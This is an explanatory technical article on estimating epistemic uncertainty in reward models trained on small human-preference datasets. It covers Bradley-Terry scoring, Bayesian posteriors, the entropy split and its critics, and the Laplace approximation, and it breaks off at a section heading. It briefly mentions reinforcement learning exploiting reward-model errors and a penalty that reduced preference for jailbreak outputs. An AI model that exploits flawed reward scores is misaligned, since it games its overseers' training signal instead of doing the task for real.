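# Epistemic uncertainty in language models fine-tuned on small preference datasets, and its estimation by Bayesian deep learning

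## Preference data, reward models and the parameters that few comparisons leave open

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers adapt it to a particular purpose by fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller dataset made for that purpose. When the purpose is to give answers that people like, the dataset usually consists of human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers often use these judgements to build a reward model, which gives each answer a score and is trained to score preferred answers higher. They can then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

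A few hundred or a few thousand judgements are too few to determine the millions or billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a network. Many parameter settings fit the judgements about equally well but give different scores to answers unlike the ones in the training data. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which setting is right. Bayesian deep learning is an attempt to represent it with a probability distribution over parameters instead of one trained setting. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a large network, so every practical method approximates it. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such methods, names two main uses for the uncertainty estimates: choosing which comparisons to pay people to make, and keeping reinforcement learning from exploiting scores that are high only because the reward model is wrong.

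### From comparisons to scores

A preference comparison is one human judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and pick the better summary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had tried asking for numerical scores instead and found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ones. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

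To get from comparisons back to scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score, or reward, of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then the logistic function of the reward difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.95.

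The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the constant varies by prompt, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The level of a score is thus a convention (Stiennon and colleagues shift theirs so that the human-written reference summaries average zero), and a reward model's uncertainty about it means little. The useful quantity is the model's uncertainty about the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt.

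Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices probable. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the other, the loss on one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the model puts the preferred answer ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it puts the wrong answer ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. There is a catch with small datasets. A flexible network can easily rank every training pair correctly, and once it does, doubling all the scores lowers the loss further, and doubling them again lowers it further still. The loss alone never settles on how confident the model should be. Something else has to: a penalty on large weights, say, or an early stop. Ziegler and colleagues made a single pass through their data to avoid overfitting to so few labels.

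### Building on a backbone

A reward model needs a representation of language to score text, and a few thousand comparisons are too few to learn one from. Developers therefore start from a pretrained language model, called the backbone, and choose how many of its parameters to train.

The most thorough option is to train all the weights. Stiennon and colleagues started with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. They added a single randomly initialized linear layer as the reward head, which turns the backbone's internal features into one number, and trained the whole network on the comparisons.

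LoRA adapters train far fewer parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ and only $A$ and $B$ are trained. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the backbone. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, $A$ and $B$ together have $r(n + m)$ parameters, where the rank $r$ is their shared inner dimension. At rank 8 and a width of 4,096, the example sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), this is 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues report up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters.

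The developer can also freeze the backbone and train only the reward head, which is either a linear layer or a small network. Each prompt and answer goes through the backbone once, and the developer stores the resulting feature vector. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas et al., 2024) uses this approach. Training a head takes so little compute that the developer can train many, but a head can only use distinctions already present in the frozen features.

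Even the smallest of these has more parameters than a small preference dataset can determine. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. A linear head on 4,096 features has 4,096 weights, and one LoRA pair has sixteen times as many. Raw counts exaggerate the problem, since most directions in parameter space hardly affect any prediction, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt GPT-3. Even so, 500 comparisons are unlikely to determine all the parameters that do affect predictions.

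Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a language model $\pi$ defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may drift from it. DPO uses this reward in the Bradley-Terry loss, so a small set of comparisons leaves some of the language model's parameters undetermined, as it does with a reward model.

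### Why the datasets are small, and how noisy they are

Careful labelling is slow. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take over four years of full-time work. That time is expensive if only a doctor or a mathematician can tell which answer is right. Old labels rarely help with a new task, because a preference between two summaries of a Reddit post has little to do with what makes a good legal letter. If the aim is to capture one person's tastes, that person has to do all the judging, and 500 comparisons at the same pace would take a full working week.

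How well a small dataset works depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues taught a model to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style with 5,000 comparisons, each a choice of the best of four continuations. People preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time, and a model trained on 20,000 comparisons only nearly tied with it. Summarisation took more data, and Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human labels for it. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and Gleave and Irving, working with the data from that project, count 92,858 in the training portion. In summarisation, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1%.

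Part of the reason is that people disagree. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers agreed 72% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. The researchers themselves, judging a subset, agreed with one another 73% of the time. Melo and colleagues put the typical range for preference data at 60% to 75%. (Ziegler and colleagues report about 60% agreement among themselves, but on choices among four, where chance is 25%, so that figure belongs on a different scale.)

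The Bradley-Terry model can translate these agreement rates into reward differences. Suppose that every pair were equally hard, and that each labeller independently picked the better answer with probability $p$. Two labellers would then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 72% agreement implies $p = 0.83$, or a reward difference of 1.6. This is a rough estimate because real pairs vary in difficulty, but it predicts that the majority of three labels should agree with a further judge 78% of the time, close to the 77% agreement with a researcher that Stiennon and colleagues measured. Under these assumptions, even a perfect reward model would disagree with about one label in six.

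### Two models that fit the same comparisons

Suppose a toy reward model has two features, an answer's length and its accuracy, and the reward is $w_L \cdot \text{length} + w_A \cdot \text{accuracy}$. If the preferred answer in every training pair is one unit longer and one unit more accurate, the reward difference is $w_L + w_A$ for every pair.

The new comparison sets a long wrong answer against a short right one, again one unit apart on each feature. The reward difference in favour of the long wrong answer is $w_L - w_A$. Here are three settings of the weights:

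| Setting | $w_L$ | $w_A$ | Probability of each training label | Probability that people prefer the long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy only | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half and half | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three have exactly the same training loss, 0.13, so the data do not favour any of them. A thousand more pairs of the same sort would not distinguish them, but a few labels on pairs like the new one would. This is the reason for choosing queries by uncertainty.

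Features are correlated in this way in real datasets too. The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues became what they call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have used it as a quick check for accuracy, so the labels did little to distinguish copying from accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which labellers made small edits that improved a summary, and measured how often the larger reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human judges. On edits that made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% and 76.4%. This wider gap is what one would expect if the better summaries in the training data were mostly also the longer ones, although labellers who really preferred fuller summaries would have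 produced some of the same bias.

### Prior, posterior and prediction

Ordinary training returns a point estimate, which is a single setting of the parameters with no record of the alternatives. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models with 3 to 10 random seeds, because the order of the data and the starting weights of the reward head both affected the result, and kept the run that did best on validation data. This is a reasonable way to get a good model, but it discards the runs that might have shown what the data left undetermined. Gleave and Irving criticize earlier work in general for using a single point estimate, which hides the fact that several parameter settings may agree on the training set but disagree on new inputs.

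The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution that expresses which parameters are plausible before any comparison comes in. A common choice is a Gaussian. The posterior is this distribution after updating on the dataset $D$. It weights each setting by its prior plausibility and by the probability it gives to the labels that people actually chose:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

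To predict a new comparison, one averages over the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, D) = \int \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

If each weight in the toy model has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum $w_L + w_A$ and the difference $w_L - w_A$ are independent, each with variance 2. The likelihood of the training pairs depends only on the sum, so more comparisons shift and narrow the posterior for the sum, while the posterior for the difference stays the same as its prior, however many comparisons there are. Averaged over the posterior, the probability that the long wrong answer is preferred to the short right one is 0.5, but nearly half of the posterior lies on weights that put this probability above 0.73 or below 0.27.

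A point estimate at the peak of this posterior would have $w_L = w_A$. It would also predict 0.5, but without any indication that the weights are uncertain.

### Two reasons for a prediction of one half

A prediction of 0.5 can also be correct. If two summaries are equally good, labellers will split evenly, and no further data will change that. This uncertainty, which comes from variation in the labels themselves, is called aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard illustration of how it differs from epistemic uncertainty. Someone who does not speak Swahili may be as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" as they are about how a coin will land, but only the first uncertainty can be resolved in advance, by looking the word up in a dictionary. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only has to guess,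 but it does to someone who can postpone the decision or collect more data.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty. With preferences, the obvious feature to add is the labeller's identity. If half the labellers like long answers and half like short ones, the labels look like noise to a model that doesn't know who gave them. In the toy model, more training data does not reduce epistemic uncertainty, because the extra data never separates length from accuracy. This is an exception to the usual expectation, which *JUCAL* also states, that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grows.

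In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two terms are too few for all the meanings researchers give them. They find that "epistemic uncertainty" is used both for uncertainty about parameters and for the part of predictive uncertainty that more data would remove, and these can differ. In a reward model, for example, a constant added inside the reward head raises every score equally, so no comparison can determine it and no preference prediction depends on it. Its posterior stays as wide as the prior however many comparisons are collected. For preference data, the uncertainty worth measuring is therefore the kind that affects the reward difference, and a formula from information theory gives one way to separate it from label noise.

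### Log-likelihood and calibration

Tests of these predictions often use two measures. The first, the test log-likelihood, is the average log probability that the model gave to the answer people chose, over comparisons kept out of training. Higher values are better. A model that outputs 0.5 for every comparison gets −0.69. With labels as noisy as in the equal-difficulty calculation above, a model with exactly the right probabilities would get about −0.45, which is only about 0.24 higher. A confident mistake can lower the average a lot, because a comparison in which the model gave a probability of 0.99 to the answer people rejected contributes −4.6.

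Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of a hundred preferences, about ninety of them should turn out as predicted. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and averages the gap, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{mean predicted probability in } B_m\,\big|$$

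If a bin holds half of the test set, with a mean prediction of 0.9 and an observed frequency of 0.75, it adds 0.075 to the expected calibration error (ECE). Because the order of the two answers is arbitrary, *RewardUQ* includes every test comparison in both orders, with the label flipped. A model that outputs 0.5 for every comparison then has an ECE of exactly zero, so a low ECE is weak evidence of a good model without log-likelihood or accuracy.

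Both measures depend only on the predictive probability. In the comparison between the long wrong answer and the short right one, the posterior with high disagreement and the point estimate with equal weights both predict 0.5, so they score the same on both measures.

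## From a distribution over parameters to a number for epistemic uncertainty

A measure of epistemic uncertainty can distinguish the toy model's posterior from its point estimate only if it depends on the posterior's spread, which in turn depends on the data.

### How comparisons narrow the posterior

Take a reward model with a single weight $w$, and pairs of answers that differ by one unit on its single feature, so that the reward difference is $w$. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It is easiest to work with the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, because each comparison simply adds to it. The amount added is the curvature of the loss on that comparison:

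$$\frac{d^2}{dw^2}\big[-\log \sigma(w)\big] = \sigma(w)\,\big(1-\sigma(w)\big) = p(1-p)$$

If the predicted probability $p$ is near 0.5, this comes to 0.25. Treating the posterior as a Gaussian, its standard deviation after $n$ such comparisons is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + n/4}}$$

With a prior standard deviation of 1 and comparisons at $p = 0.5$, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71 after 4 comparisons, 0.20 after 100 and 0.02 after 10,000. Comparisons with a predictable outcome add much less precision. At $p = 0.99$ the curvature is about 0.01, so 25 such comparisons add about as much precision as one at $p = 0.5$.

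A real reward head has thousands of weights. For a linear head, *RewardUQ* gives the precision as a matrix, to which each comparison adds a term built from the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. This narrows the posterior along that difference and doesn't change it in perpendicular directions. If the differences in 500 comparisons all lie in the same direction, the standard deviation in that direction falls from 1 to 0.09. If they lie in 500 perpendicular directions, each direction gets only one comparison, and its standard deviation falls only to 0.89. In the toy model, the differences in all training pairs lie in the same direction, which is why the standard deviation of $w_L - w_A$ stays at 1.41 however many pairs are added.

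### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

The usual way to turn this spread into a number for a particular pair comes from information theory. Write $p_\theta$ for the probability that setting $\theta$ gives to the first answer being preferred, and $\bar p$ for the average of $p_\theta$ over the posterior. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is

$$h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats at $p = 0.5$. One nat is 1.44 bits.

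The mutual information between the label $Y$ and the parameters measures how far the individual settings' predictions lie from the average prediction:

$$I(Y;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[p_\theta \ln\frac{p_\theta}{\bar p} + (1-p_\theta)\ln\frac{1-p_\theta}{1-\bar p}\right]$$

Now write each logarithm of a ratio as a difference of logarithms. The terms with $\ln p_\theta$ and $\ln(1-p_\theta)$ add up to minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the remaining terms $p_\theta$ appears only as a multiplier, so averaging replaces it with $\bar p$, and these terms add up to $h(\bar p)$. Rearranged, this is

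$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[h(p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew the right parameters. The epistemic term is the rest. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still describes this split as standard for active learning (choosing which data to label) and for detecting inputs unlike the training data. In practice, one estimates the averages over the posterior from a handful of samples. A point estimate amounts to one sample, so its epistemic term is zero by construction, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes of its single-model baseline.

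Here are four pairs of answers, each with two posterior samples:

| Predictions of the two samples | Mean | Expected entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Variance of the probability | Standard deviation of the reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
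| 0.99 and 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.00002 | 2.3 |

The first three pairs of samples have the same mean prediction, so they have the same total entropy, 0.69. In the first pair, both samples predict an even split, so all of the entropy is aleatoric. In the third, each sample gives a fairly high probability to a different answer, and more than half of the entropy is epistemic.

For the toy model's pair of a long wrong answer and a short right one, the mutual information is 0.15 nats under the posterior and zero under the point estimate. A hundred labels on such pairs, if they split about evenly, would reduce the posterior value to 0.005 nats.

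### Variance as an alternative

Variance splits in the same way. A yes-or-no label has variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]$$

For the samples at 0.1 and 0.9, this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Variance and mutual information usually rank pairs similarly, but they don't have to. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that variance measures disagreement only through second moments. For instance, a posterior with 32% of its weight at probability 0, 36% at 0.5 and 32% at 1 also has variance 0.16, but its mutual information is 0.44 instead of 0.37.

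One can also skip the probabilities and take the variance of the reward difference itself. The last row of the table shows how much this matters. Its two samples disagree about the reward difference slightly more than those in the third row do, yet they practically agree about the label. For small disagreements the link is

$$I(Y;\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\text{reward difference}]$$

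The factor $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes one-sided.

Which number to use depends on what it is for. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives the measure of uncertainty from the decision at hand. If the loss is the squared error of a point prediction, the matching measure is variance, and if it is the negative log-likelihood of a probabilistic prediction, the measure is entropy. For predicting labels, the relevant measure of epistemic uncertainty is therefore the mutual information. Reinforcement learning, however, maximises the scores, so the variance of the reward difference in the last row matters there, because the better answer's lead is twice as large under one of those samples as under the other.

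### Two ways to measure the wrong spread

Giving each answer its own error bar causes two problems with preference data, even though a reward model scores one answer at a time.

Suppose three separately trained models score a pair of answers at 1 and 0, at 6 and 5, and at −3 and −4. The standard deviation of the first answer's score is 4.5, which looks like wild disagreement. But all three models put the first answer ahead by 1 and predict 0.73. They differ only by an additive constant, which the Bradley-Terry loss never pins down. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty to the training loss of its ensembles, proportional to

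$$\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) + r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

Adding a constant to both scores changes their sum but not their difference, so the penalty pulls their average towards zero without opposing any preference between them. *RewardUQ* calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. The penalty only acts on training pairs, so scores on an unfamiliar prompt may still drift up or down together.

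Errors that the two answers share cause the same trouble in a milder form. The variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}[r_1 - r_2] = \mathrm{Var}[r_1] + \mathrm{Var}[r_2] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[r_1, r_2]$$

Two answers to one prompt usually share features such as the topic, so a model's errors in scoring them are often in the same direction. Suppose the scores are 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The reward difference then has a standard deviation of only 0.45, and one standard deviation either way gives preference probabilities from 0.63 to 0.81.

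*RewardUQ* instead computes its bounds on the preference probability from a separate interval for each answer's score, comparing the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. In this example, the bounds are 0.27 and 0.95. Such bounds can't be too narrow relative to the spread of the score difference, but they can be far too wide. Treating the two errors as independent and adding their variances can overstate or understate the spread, because it ignores both positive and negative correlations. Subtracting the two scores within each posterior sample before measuring the spread avoids both problems.

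### Is the split real?

The algebra behind the entropy decomposition is undisputed, but researchers disagree about whether its two terms properly measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that they don't.

Wimmer and colleagues start from someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no outcome, and represent this ignorance by a flat distribution over $p$ from 0 to 1. The formula attributes 0.28 bits of that person's uncertainty to epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits to aleatoric, although one would expect nearly all of it to be epistemic. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when half of the distribution is at $p = 0$ and half at $p = 1$, and a person with that belief already knows that the labels have no noise. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict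 between hypotheses more than ignorance.

They also object that the aleatoric term averages over all plausible settings, including the wrong ones. In the toy model, the expected entropy for the long wrong answer against the short right one is 0.54 nats. The true figure is 0.37 if people care only about accuracy, in the proportions of the earlier table, and 0.69 if they weigh length and accuracy equally, but the model has no data that distinguishes these cases.

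The same thing happens in trained networks. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on 1% to 100% of two datasets and estimated uncertainty with ensembles of ten networks and with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network. The noise in the images does not depend on how many of them the model has seen, yet in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as data was added. The epistemic estimate was mostly low for small samples, which suggests that it could also be too low for a model fine-tuned on 500 comparisons.

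*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats mutual information as an estimate of the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, and shows that this estimate can be poor. The test used models simple enough for exact Bayesian updating, so approximation could not have caused the errors. With few data points, the models simulated future data poorly, and the estimates were far off. The quantity being estimated also depends on how the new data are gathered. In the toy model, labels on pairs of the new sort would remove almost all of the 0.15 nats, though unlimited further pairs of the old sort would remove none.

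A third line of evidence is that the two terms are strongly correlated. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the decomposition to twelve methods on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that they put the images in the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. With two estimators built for different purposes, the correlation fell to 0.15, so the data do not make a high correlation unavoidable.

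The approximation above suggests one reason to expect the same for preferences. If the variance of the reward difference is similar across pairs, mutual information and expected entropy are both highest when the predicted probability is 0.5, and both fall as it approaches 0 or 1.

Small ensembles also limit how much of the total uncertainty can be counted as epistemic, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose that four of five posterior samples put the probability that people prefer an answer at exactly 0, and the fifth puts it at 0.1. The total entropy is 0.098 nats, of which 0.033 is epistemic, the most possible for any five samples with that total. With unlimited samples, all 0.098 could be epistemic, because 2% of them could give a probability of 1 and the rest 0. Five samples can't represent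 a 2% minority, so the epistemic share is capped on exactly those inputs where every model is confident. Christensen and colleagues found that the epistemic share grew as they added networks to an ensemble and shrank to about 20% in their largest networks, although they don't claim that the cap is the only cause.

### What survives the criticism

Some of the replies change the measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to Wimmer and colleagues with measures computed separately for each possible label, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a label-by-label variance split on the grounds that it avoids the violations they found. The split does avoid one of them, because shifting a belief about $p$ without changing its width alters the mutual information but not the variance. The flat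 distribution is still a problem. Its variance is 0.083, a third of the total variance of 0.25, and the belief split evenly between 0 and 1 again scores highest.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) tries to justify the split by deriving the aleatoric and epistemic terms from the expected loss under the model's own probabilities. The derivation works for any proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the reported probabilities are the true ones. Each such loss gives its own version of the split, which explains why there are so many. The derivation can't make a posterior based on little data any more accurate.

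Mutual information is easier to defend as a tool for active learning than as a measure of ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues themselves note that it was originally used in active learning to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, and conflict between hypotheses is useful for that purpose. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found that it estimates what the next label would reveal about the parameters more accurately than it estimates how unlimited data would change the predictions. So it is reasonable to rank comparisons by mutual information, as the query rule BALD does, but much less reasonable to interpret 0.15 nats as the amount of uncertainty that more labelling will remove.

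Noisy labels may degrade even the ranking. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty drop to near-random performance when aleatoric uncertainty is non-trivial. Aleatoric uncertainty is high in preference data, where two labellers may agree only 72% of the time.

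### When the uncertainty comes from people disagreeing

Disagreement between people is a good test of any such measure, because a model can learn the rate of disagreement precisely. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B and 20% prefer B. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry model estimates a reward difference of 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8 that A is preferred. If the prior variance of that difference is 1, a thousand labels on such pairs reduce its standard deviation to 0.08. The expected entropy is still 0.50 nats, and the mutual information is close to zero. This is correct because almost nothing about the parameters remains to be learned, but the single reward doesn't show that the labellers fall into two groups.

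In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the labeller's identity "hidden context" because it affects the label but isn't an input to the model. They proved that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer is preferred to the alternatives. The count doesn't reflect how strong the preferences are. If the 80% prefer A by 1 unit of utility and the 20% prefer B by 10, average utility is 1.2 units higher for B, but the reward model still ranks A first. Their own example is a college-admissions chatbot that learns to give less information about a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off.

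To fix this, they predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tried it on a dataset in which some labellers had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The predicted distributions showed where the two aims conflicted. Penalising answers with a wide distribution also made the model much less likely to prefer the output of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safety training.

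In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on numerical ratings. Its head outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and they take the sum of the variances as the aleatoric uncertainty. The more accurate of their two training methods draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over the draws, this loss is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so it is lowest when the variance is zero, however much the ratings differ. The other method, maximum likelihood, favours a realistic variance, but on the RewardBench test of reward models it did slightly worse than an ordinary head that predicts no variance (91.7 against 92.0 from one starting model, 87.6 against 88.3 from another). The accuracy gains are therefore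 weak evidence that the model has learned how much people disagree.

Learning the spread from comparisons is harder still. *RewardUQ* shows that Gaussian noise in the rewards only flattens the logistic curve, pushing predictions towards 0.5. A reward difference of 1 without noise and a difference of about 1.6 with a noise variance of 4 both give a predicted probability of 0.73, so labels on that pair alone can't distinguish them. The standard Bradley-Terry model already accounts for randomness in the labels, and *RewardUQ* leaves out the extra noise. Labels that record who disagreed with whom help more. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that its aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement only on datasets that included such annotations.

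The spread describes people, not the model's ignorance, however well the model learns it. The head that predicts the variance is also a point estimate, trained on the same limited data as the mean, and it may still predict a small variance on an unfamiliar prompt. Lou and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty separately, by training three copies of the model with different random seeds and taking the largest gap between their rewards. Numerical ratings fix the level of the scores, so an additive constant can't inflate that gap as it can in models trained on comparisons.

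## The Laplace approximation: a Gaussian fitted around the trained weights

The one-weight example above treated the posterior as a Gaussian and took its precision from the curvature of the loss. This is the Laplace approximation, which dates back to Pierre-Simon Laplace's work in 1774. David MacKay made the first extensive study of it for neural networks in 1992, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). The method is practical because it starts from a model already trained in the ordinary way. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a software library that adds the approximation to a trained network in a few lines of code, and *laplax* (2025) offers similar tools for the JAX programming framework.

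### From trained weights to a predicted probability

The first step is to train the model to its most probable weights. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is the training loss plus a penalty that comes from the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and precision $\lambda$ for each weight, this is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

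so the familiar penalty on large weights is a Gaussian prior under another name. The loss here is a sum over comparisons, whereas training code usually averages. A penalty coefficient of $c$ on the average loss therefore corresponds to a prior precision of $nc$.

The second step is to measure the curvature at the minimum, $\hat\theta$. The slope there is zero, so the loss nearby is approximately

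$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. The third step simply reads off its mean, $\hat\theta$, and its covariance, $H^{-1}$. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the Gaussian is narrow in that direction.

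For a deep network, the exact Hessian may have negative curvature in some directions, and its inverse is then not a valid covariance. The usual replacement is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which for the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$H \approx \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, g_i g_i^\top$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for comparison $i$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of its reward difference with respect to the parameters. This matrix omits the network's own curvature, as though the reward difference were linear in the parameters. For common losses it equals the Fisher information matrix.

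The last step carries the uncertainty over to a new pair. One could draw weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw, but Daxberger and colleagues warn that this can work poorly. They cite an explanation by Immer and colleagues: the Gauss-Newton matrix belongs to a linearised network, and the sampled weights go through the original one. The remedy is to linearise the predictions too. The reward difference for the new pair then has a Gaussian distribution, with mean $m$ equal to the trained model's own reward difference and variance

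$$s^2 = g_*^\top H^{-1} g_*$$

where $g_*$ is the gradient of the new reward difference. Averaging the logistic function over this Gaussian has no exact formula, but a good approximation is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, D) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

A reward difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 if $s$ is 0, 0.84 if $s$ is 1 and 0.72 if $s$ is 3. As $s$ grows, the average moves towards 0.5 but never crosses it, because the Gaussian is symmetric around $m$. So with linearised predictions, the Laplace approximation can improve a reward model's log-likelihood and calibration but can't change which answer it ranks first.

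### The linear head

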